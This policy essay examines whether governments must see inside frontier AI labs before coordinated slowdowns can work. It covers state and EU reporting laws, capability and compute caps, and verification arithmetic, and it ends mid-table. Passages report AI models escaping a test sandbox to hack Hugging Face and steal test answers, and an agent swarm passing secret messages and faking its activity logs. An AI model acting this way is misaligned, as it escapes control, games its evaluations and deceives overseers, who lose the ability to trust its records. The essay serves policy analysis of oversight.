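# Government visibility as a prerequisite for coordinated slowdowns of frontier AI

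## What government visibility and a coordinated slowdown mean

Government visibility is a government's knowledge of what AI developers have built, what they are training and what they use internally, including unreleased systems. In a coordinated slowdown, two or more companies or states deliberately slow their frontier AI development, each on condition that the others do the same. The frontier is the highest level of capability AI models have reached, and a frontier developer is a company or state project that trains models at or near it. The best-known American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

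During 2026, employees of frontier AI companies and some legislators began to say openly that the world may need to slow AI development. Some people add that governments cannot do this without knowing what developers are building. Critics reply that governments mostly use such knowledge to compete, make purchases and decide who gets access. The dispute exists because developers know a good deal about their models that nobody else knows yet.

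### From training to release

A frontier model begins as a training run, in which the developer passes a huge body of data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the network's numerical weights until it predicts the data well. In later rounds, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. During and after training, staff run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, especially in dangerous areas such as hacking, biology or AI research. In the next stage, internal deployment, engineers and researchers use the model inside the company, often to build its successor. Finally, the developer may release the model to customers.

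For weeks or months, the developer's own staff may be the only people who can try the model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. They also expect internal models to be stronger than public ones and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards. They think the gap between internal and public models may widen as models gain skills useful to both attackers and defenders, and as developers use AI to speed up their own research.

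Outsiders have mostly learned of such models when a company chose to disclose them. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By contrast, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had been hacked, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing two models, one of them unreleased, on hacking tasks in a sandbox with no internet access. The models broke out through an unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

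Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company noticed only after the hack. A government that relied on OpenAI's reports could have known no more than OpenAI did. OpenAI also described the stronger model as a research prototype that it never meant to release, so a government that examined models only at release would never have examined it.

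### What a government can see, and how deeply

The easiest things for a government to see are hardware, such as chips and data centres, and the amount of computation used in a training run. Several laws already rely on a compute threshold, which is a limit or trigger set by that amount. California and New York both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. A regulator who knows that a developer has crossed the threshold knows that a large model exists but knows little about what it can do.

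Learning what a model can do requires testing it, preferably in the version the developer's staff use. For the July test, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block high-risk hacking in its public products. An official who tried only the public product could have badly underestimated the model's capabilities.

Research activity is another thing a government could monitor, and the most relevant part here is automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, expects that once AI runs the whole research loop, a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 would take at most 24 hours instead of three to six months. thezvi remarks that such results come from drawing straight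 lines on logarithmic graphs, and the figure deserves no more trust than that kind of extrapolation. But if Hammond is even roughly right about the direction, tests of a finished model would be out of date within days, and a government would need to watch the research itself.

Finally, visibility covers incidents, such as theft of model weights and models escaping from a test environment or trying to deceive their developer. Incidents give officials evidence about safeguards as well as about models' abilities.

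A government can examine any of these at different depths. The shallowest is the company report, in which the developer decides what to measure and how to describe it. With test access, a government's own experts evaluate the model, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do, but they don't see the rest of the company. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, can also see how staff train, monitor and use their systems. The deepest level is inspection of premises and logs, which can extend to a whole lab.

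An independent report on the July breach by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives some idea of what deeper visibility can reveal. According to Mission Local, METR described a "swarm" of agents that left secret messages for one another inside OpenAI's systems and faked parts of their own activity logs. Nobody could have found this by questioning a finished model from outside. The faked logs also mean that inspectors cannot take a machine's records at face value if the machine helped produce them.

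Governments can get this visibility much more easily at home, where they can order companies to file reports or admit inspectors. A government also has some leverage over foreign companies that want to sell in its market, which is how the European Union reaches American developers. For a foreign state project, or a company that sells nothing in its market, it must rely on spying, published models, or whatever the other state agrees to show. The US government might have evaluators embedded at a lab in San Francisco but know nothing about a lab in Beijing beyond what that lab has released.

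### Slowdowns, pauses and delayed releases

Companies can arrange a slowdown among themselves. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for this, would have developers pause together when evaluations find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In September 2026, the sponsors of three state AI laws called on all frontier labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Hammond has outlined an industry consortium that would have narrow exemptions from antitrust law, fund an independent verification body, and enforce a protocol for coordinated delays.

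A single state can also impose a slowdown by law. The companies then exchange no promises, but none has to fear that its domestic rivals will carry on. Foreign rivals still can, which is the reason for the most ambitious version, an agreement between states. Some experts whom Nolan cites have nuclear arms control in mind as the model, with verification and mutual constraint. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

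The condition "if the others do the same" exists because of what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer may prefer that everybody slow down, but each does better for itself by racing whatever the rest do, because it gains a lead if they slow and avoids falling behind if they don't. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, rejects the analogy. Irving thinks the situation is now so dangerous that stopping alone is rational, and that one lab's stopping makes it easier for the next to stop. Which view is right depends on how large the danger is. thezvi does not yet side with Irving but became less sure after the July breach.

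Slowdowns also vary in degree. A pause stops development entirely, and Senator Bernie Sanders demanded one from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August 2026. "Pacing" usually means a smaller slowdown. Ball describes it as a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

A delayed release is different from a slowdown in development. In the summer of 2026, Nolan reports, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and the Trump administration made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Nothing in Nolan's account suggests that training or research stopped. A developer that withholds a finished model from the public can still use it to build the next one, in which case the delay only widens the gap between what insiders and outsiders know. Work can also slow before a model is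 ready for release. In August OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work with the model until it had stronger security, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI did this without a commitment from anyone else, so it was not a coordinated slowdown either.

### What the law already shows governments

In December 2026, one American state law on unreleased frontier models is in force, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the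 death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers file the summaries confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

SB 53 gives the state only the shallowest view of internal deployment, through a summary of whatever assessment the company made. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company has a reason to assess less when a law ties reporting to risk assessments but sets no minimum for them. The developer must publish a fuller report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party. The information may also stay with the state. California officials can pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports on to the federal government, but that clause does not list the internal-use summaries.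 Arnold and Llerena find restrictions of this kind confusing, since the federal government would be the one to act on a threat to national security.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the Hugging Face breach met all those conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* later relayed a Politico report that neither this breach nor similar ones at Anthropic and Meta had triggered the law. OpenAI had disclosed this alarming incident voluntarily, and then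 asked California for stricter rules. In September the governor ordered state agencies to develop new ones, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed three unfinished tasks for California: strengthening the state's ecosystem for evaluating and assessing AI, getting enough information on serious incidents to the government, and responding to AI that fully automates its own development.

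New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It requires the same summaries of internal-use risk every three months, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, and creates a state office that can write further reporting rules and share the summaries with other agencies (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, goes further and is the first to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

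The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A voluntary code of practice details how companies can demonstrate compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework must estimate when the company expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now, which gives the AI Office advance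 notice. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

The AI Office still receives the most detailed information about a particular model late. Signatories must give the office a full report on a model before placing it on the European market, according to the law firm BCLP, so a model that stays inside an American company may never require one. Staffing also limits the office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the group Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

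In September 2026, senators were still negotiating over a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Federal officials have other channels to the labs, including the June 2026 executive order and the White House Accord.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints it in full. The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of capabilities then outpacing anyone's ability to understand or control them. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but competition keeps any one company or country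 from slowing alone, and the tools for slowing together do not exist. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but do not ask anyone to slow down now.

On the first day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. thezvi counted 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison gave a count of 1,324 at the start of August. Based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories are a small minority of staff, but a senior one that includes Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and according to Axios,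 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that his company had helped shape the wording. The statement is therefore partly the companies' position as well as a plea from their staff.

The statement barely addresses visibility, mentioning only existing work on monitoring model *releases*. In a separate comment, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the signers, links visibility to a slowdown. Wolfe proposes starting with stronger domestic transparency about frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, because neither the public nor policymakers can make decisions about things they have no information on, but adds that transparency alone will not solve an international race. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders want the option of a slowdown, but most signers took no position on whether governments must see inside the labs first.

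### The argument in numbered form

Spelled out, the case for visibility has four premises.

1. A government cannot negotiate limits on capabilities it cannot see, because it does not know what to ask for or what it would be giving up.
2. A government cannot verify that rivals are keeping to an agreement if it cannot see what they are doing. Verification here means any way for one party to check on another.
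3. A government cannot use emergency powers against a system it does not know exists.
4. The knowledge must come early, while there is still time to bargain, check or intervene.

Advocates then argue that early knowledge enables restraint. This follows from their premises if "enables" means that knowledge removes an obstacle to restraint. The premises offer no support for the stronger claim that governments which know early will tend to hold back.

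The difference is between a necessary and a sufficient condition. Visibility (V) is necessary for a slowdown (S) if a slowdown cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees one. The four premises are meant to show that visibility is necessary, but one genuine slowdown that governments had no visibility into would refute that as a general rule. One government that knew early and pressed on would refute the claim that visibility is sufficient, which few people would defend. Most advocates need a claim about likelihood, that the chance of a slowdown given visibility, P(S | V), is substantially higher than the chance without it, P(S | not V).

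If a coordinated slowdown cannot happen without government visibility, then visibility can never make one less likely. It can still do harm when no slowdown follows, because officials who learn how far a rival has got may push their own developers to go faster.

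## Negotiating limits on capabilities a government cannot see

The first premise is that a government cannot negotiate limits on capabilities it cannot see. To agree on a limit, a government has to recognise that restraint is in its own interest, define what it is limiting, and know where each side stands relative to it. A government that knows nothing about unreleased models can still want restraint, but the limit it agrees to may be meaningless.

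### Whether restraint is in a state's interest

A state gains from a mutual slowdown if the harm it avoids matters more to it than the advantage it gives up. Knowledge of unreleased models can change how officials judge both. Officials who watch an unreleased model break into well-defended software will probably take the danger more seriously than officials who have only tried a public chatbot. They may also decide that their country has a lead worth keeping.

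But a government can want a limit without any of this knowledge. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue from how developers train models in general and from the view, which they say many experts hold, that future AI has around a 10% chance of causing human extinction, so a government can follow the argument without inspecting a lab.

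Political leaders had heard the warnings by September 2026. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council that month, and that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman each announced that their companies were slowing some development. President Trump told reporters that same month that "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Better information would not necessarily remove that conflict. Still, the public warnings were general, and Trump might have reacted differently to a demonstration.

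### A cap that one side has already passed

Governments' lack of information becomes a bigger problem when negotiators try to set a numerical limit. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026 the best public score was 174, and the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Suppose two governments agree that nobody may go beyond the public frontier and write a cap of 174 into the treaty, but one developer has an unreleased model six months ahead of anything public. At the trend of 14 points a year, that model would be at about 174 + 14 × 0.5 = 181. The developer would already be seven points over the cap when the leaders signed, and the negotiators on both sides would think everyone was complying.

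The mistake also changes what each side is giving up. Suppose the other country's best public model scores 167, and its developers also have an unreleased model, six months ahead, that scores 174. The treaty would then leave the follower no room to improve and force the leader to shelve its best model, while the negotiators would believe that it froze the leader and let the follower catch up by seven points. Either government might have refused the treaty if it had known this.

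The six-month lead is an assumption. With a three-month lead, the hidden model would be at about 177.5, and if progress has sped up, the gap would be larger. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A hidden six-month lead would double that time if an American company held it, or eliminate it if the Chinese company did.

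A government needs to know about unreleased models mainly when the limit is close to what developers can already do. If the treaty instead set the limit at 200, about two years ahead of the public frontier on the trend, a developer with a hidden lead of six months or even a year would still be under it at signing. Advocates of a slowdown usually want a close limit, because one two years away would not slow developers until the two years were nearly up.

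### The dispute over perplexity

The example also assumes that both sides accept the index as a measure, but the leading companies do not agree on what to measure. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

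Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a text in small pieces and gives a probability to every piece that might come next. If p1, p2, … pN are the probabilities it gave to the N pieces that really did come next, then

perplexity = (1 / (p1 × p2 × … × pN))^(1/N).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 to four pieces, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

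The measure is attractive to a negotiator because it is a single number, takes little computation to calculate, and falls fairly smoothly as developers add computation during the early stage of training. Two parties would have to use the same secret text and cut it into pieces the same way, but they could agree on both.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, publishing Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offering to work with OpenAI. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at completing tasks without necessarily improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a lab at the limit could keep making its models better at hacking or AI research while their perplexity stayed the same. A lab that wants to look less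 capable only has to make its model predict the test text badly.

This dispute partly supports the premise. Measuring an unreleased model's perplexity requires access to the probabilities it produces, and Kaplan could answer with figures because Anthropic has its own models to measure. A government without that access would have to choose which company to believe. But the two companies can see their own models and still disagree about which measure to use, so access alone will not define a limit.

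### Battleships and telegrams in Washington, 1921–22

The naval powers of the 1920s had to solve the same problem for battleships, with the advantage that everyone could count the ships. At the opening of the Washington Naval Conference on 12 November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap 66 of them, including ships still under construction. He named many of the ships to be scrapped. For every 10 tons of capital ships that the United States and Britain each kept, Japan would keep 6.

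Hughes could make such an offer because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch. The delegates had something definite to limit and knew roughly how much of it each navy had. They still argued over the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed for scrapping as unfinished. Japan insisted that the ship was complete and already in service. Japan kept it, and in return the United States finished two more ships and Britain built two new ones. A similar dispute over whether an AI model is finished would be much harder to settle, because the other side could not inspect it.

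The Americans were also secretly reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation, which were decoded by Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, a codebreaking office in New York. Japan was publicly demanding a ratio of 10 to 7. In a telegram of 28 November, Tokyo told its delegates that they could fall back to 10 to 6.5 and, if necessary, accept 10 to 6, provided the powers froze their fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes held out for 10 to 6. Japan accepted in December and got the freeze.

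The final treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000. At a ratio of 10 to 7, Japan would have had 367,500. Reading the telegrams therefore helped the Americans lower Japan's limit by at most 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted. The effect may have been smaller, because Japan had its own reasons to settle. Its navy was taking about a third of the national budget, and the head of the delegation, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, thought that Japan could not win a building race with the United States.

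The delegates could not have written a meaningful ratio without knowing about each other's ships. If the Americans had not read Japan's telegrams, the delegates would probably still have signed a treaty, on terms slightly better for Japan. Only the knowledge of ships resembles government visibility into AI developers. A government that intercepts a rival's instructions learns how far the rival will give way, which helps it negotiate better terms, but not what the rival has built. Yardley published the story in *The American Black Chamber* in 1931, which angered many readers in Japan and gave opponents of naval limits a grievance. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, though it had bigger reasons for leaving.

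The treaty also had the kind of gap Kaplan worries about. It limited the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, and the navies soon began competing to build cruisers of the largest permitted size.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have started to talk about AI but have not yet tried to set a limit. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a bilateral dialogue on AI without giving a date. The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS, a Washington think tank, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Officials held the first session in September as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

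Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Trump said on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. At the end of the visit, the two governments nevertheless announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two results as the White House, but the Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI.

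The governments left the important terms open. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The new name, "super intelligence", also had no legal definition. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 29 September, three days after the two countries agreed to hold talks about super intelligence, Trump signed an order giving regulators 60 days to define the term.

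The United States and China also wanted different things from the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A month later China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, 2026, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*). Those positions would be hard to reconcile even if each government knew everything about the other's models.

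Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to use the November round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could have been a first step toward a common standard. But a week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

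Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer communication to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the press the next day that the two had agreed to do some "joint guardrails" (NPR, quoted in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). That was a change from September, but Trump gave few details. Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*,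 2026).

The main public result of November was therefore a promise about how armed forces will use AI. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentioned a cap on capabilities, a shared test or a definition of an incident. A state can promise to keep humans in command without knowing how capable anyone's models are, so the talks have not yet tested whether a coordinated slowdown requires that knowledge. Meanwhile, the rivalry continued. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and in the same interview Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

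If the American and Chinese governments had wanted to negotiate a cap on capabilities at the Shenzhen talks, each would have had trouble saying how capable its own country's models were. No federal law requires an American developer to report a model that it uses only internally, and the summaries California receives may never reach Washington. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. The formal rules in both countries therefore apply mainly to released models. Officials may well learn more through private contacts, especially in China, where the Communist Party has close ties to large companies, but neither government has published an account of what it knew about unreleased models before the talks.

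Company statements fill some of the gap. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". An American negotiator could learn Zhipu's goal from this, but not how close the company is to reaching it.

### Limiting compute instead of capability

Critics of the premise reasonably reply that states can limit what goes into a model without knowing what the model can do. The Washington treaty limited the tonnage of ships and the calibre of their guns, and these limits didn't require anyone to judge which navy would win a battle.

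Scher and colleagues apply the idea to the total number of operations in a training run. Their treaty would ban new runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The parties would find existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Officials would have to know about chips and how they are used, which raises problems of verification, but they would not have to know what any lab's best model can do.

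This also avoids the problem with the cap at 174. The ban applies to new training, so owning an existing unreleased model does not breach it. But the owner keeps the advantage and can keep using the model for any research the treaty allows.

The draft acknowledges that nobody knows how much training it takes to reach dangerous capabilities, so it sets a low ceiling. Developers could not repeat the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. A government that knows little about capabilities can compensate with strict limits, but these also rule out many harmless models and may make rivals less willing to sign.

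The more serious problem comes later, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computation. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so efficiency grows slightly less than threefold a year. Other estimates go as high as 60-fold a year. If efficiency multiplies by a each year, after t years a run at the cap C achieves what would have taken C × a^t operations when the parties signed.

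Under a cap of 10^24 operations, the low estimate implies that after one year a run at the cap would be equivalent to 3 × 10^24 operations at the efficiency of the day the treaty was signed, and after two years to 9 × 10^24. The high estimate gives 6 × 10^25 after one year and 3.6 × 10^27 after two. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations. A developer that never broke the cap could match a signing-day run of that size in a little over four years on the low estimate and in less than 14 months on the high one.

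These estimates do not all measure the same thing, and some improvements help only in very large runs, so a cap on large runs might slow the improvements too. Even at the low estimate, though, a fixed threshold would be outdated within a few years.

The parties could lower the cap on a timetable, but to offset a year of progress they would have to cut it from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^23 on the low estimate, or to about 1.7 × 10^22 on the high one. The second figure is barely above the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. Negotiators who did not know which estimate was right would either let capabilities keep growing or ban nearly everything.

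Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. These restrictions bring back the need to see inside labs, since an algorithm leaves much less trace than a data centre. The proposal also lets the parties change the thresholds later. To do that sensibly, somebody has to test what developers can now achieve with a permitted amount of computation. Tests of published models would give part of the answer, but they would miss a much better method that a lab had kept secret.

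A government can therefore negotiate and sign a limit on computation while knowing very little about unreleased models, and the premise that visibility is a prerequisite is too strong if it rules this out. To keep the limit tied to a chosen level of danger, the government would need regular tests of the best models that anyone can train under the cap, including unreleased ones. That is much less than knowing everything a lab is doing, but more than the published rules of either the United States or China now require.

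## Verifying that rivals have slowed down

Even a simple limit on computation is worth little unless each side can check that the other obeys it. The second premise is that a government cannot check compliance without seeing what its rivals are doing. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the Anthropic Institute expects that Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The institute thinks this will be hard to arrange because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continues while the others stop could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who adjudicates.

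Verification requires a government to monitor its own companies as well as its rival, because most schemes begin with declarations in which each state lists its chips, data centres and large training runs for the other to check. A government that merely copies its companies' reports into its declaration is vouching for things it has not checked. In July 2026, Hugging Face contained an attack on its systems days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own models. If the United States had declared that week, under a treaty, that no American model was operating outside its test environment, the declaration would have been false, and officials in Beijing could easily have taken the mistake for a lie.

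Mistaken accusations of cheating can destroy an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) model a deal between a state that might arm and one that monitors it. They note that the more often monitoring raises false alarms, the harder the deal is to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

### How likely detection has to be

Monitoring can miss some violations and still work, as long as it makes cheating a bad bet. Suppose undetected cheating gains a state 10 and detected cheating costs it 5. If the chance of detection is p, the state can expect

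10 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 10 − 15p.

Suppose a rival state would gain 10 from cheating undetected and lose 5 if caught. It can then expect to benefit from cheating unless the chance of detection is at least two thirds. In general, the break-even chance is G / (G + L), where G is the gain from cheating undetected and L is the loss from getting caught. If the gain were 50 instead of 10, the break-even chance would rise to about 91%. A state that expects a decisive lead from cheating is therefore much harder to deter than one that expects a few months' advantage.

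Detected violations also have to be punished. Suppose the other side detects 90% of violations but acts on only 70% of those, and the cheat keeps the full gain whenever nobody acts. The chance of punishment is then 63%, which is low enough to make cheating worthwhile again. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If that is right, better monitoring will not deter much cheating without a firmer response.

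Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination. If three methods have a 40%, 30% and 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29%, which leaves a 71% chance of detection. This assumes the methods fail independently, but a state that puts its servers inside an old factory with its own power plant may evade both satellites and electricity records.

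Coe and Vaynman's model adds the speed of cheating. In each period, a secret effort costs the cheat k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side notices it with probability τ. Let S be the value that the deal saves the two sides together, and G how much better off success would leave the cheat than punishment would. Ignoring the discount on future gains, a deal can hold if

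[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose when the deal ends, either because the rival notices or because the effort succeeds and becomes obvious. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain. With S = 2, G = 10, k = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the rival must notice at least a third of the time. If λ doubles to 0.2, that minimum rises to 87.5%. The numbers are invented, but they show why automated AI research would make verification harder, because rivals have to watch a secret project much more closely if it can succeed faster.

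### What outsiders can see without permission

Huawei runs an AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates its computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the power for its computers at 170 megawatts, and its cost at $6.4 billion. The researchers worked from satellite images, company disclosures, and what they knew about cooling equipment and Huawei's chips.

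Epoch first looked at cooling, since AI chips give off a great deal of heat. Only two of the site's three zones have enough cooling for AI work. Epoch judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because a satellite image showed coloured smears on some of its cooling tower fans. These smears appear when a fan turns while the camera records one colour after another. In May 2026, Epoch concluded from similar smears and a row of parked cars that a second building had opened. A third opened by August and roughly doubled the site's capacity. Epoch expects another to open in late December, partly because the local government announced that Huawei had filed its completion papers.

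A government with no spies in China could therefore have followed the growth of Horinger to within a few months. The estimate of its computing power is less certain, because Epoch had to infer which chips Huawei installed and how full the racks are. The images also don't show what the chips are computing, so Huawei could break the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues without any visible change. If the chips run at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, the site can reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in a little over four hours.

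Smaller sites are harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out what reveals data centres of each size. The table combines their findings with how long each site would take to complete a banned training run, again assuming it runs at 40% of peak speed.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite can see | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
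|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81,000 (Horinger) | 170 MW | A large campus with cooling towers | 4 hours | 18 days |
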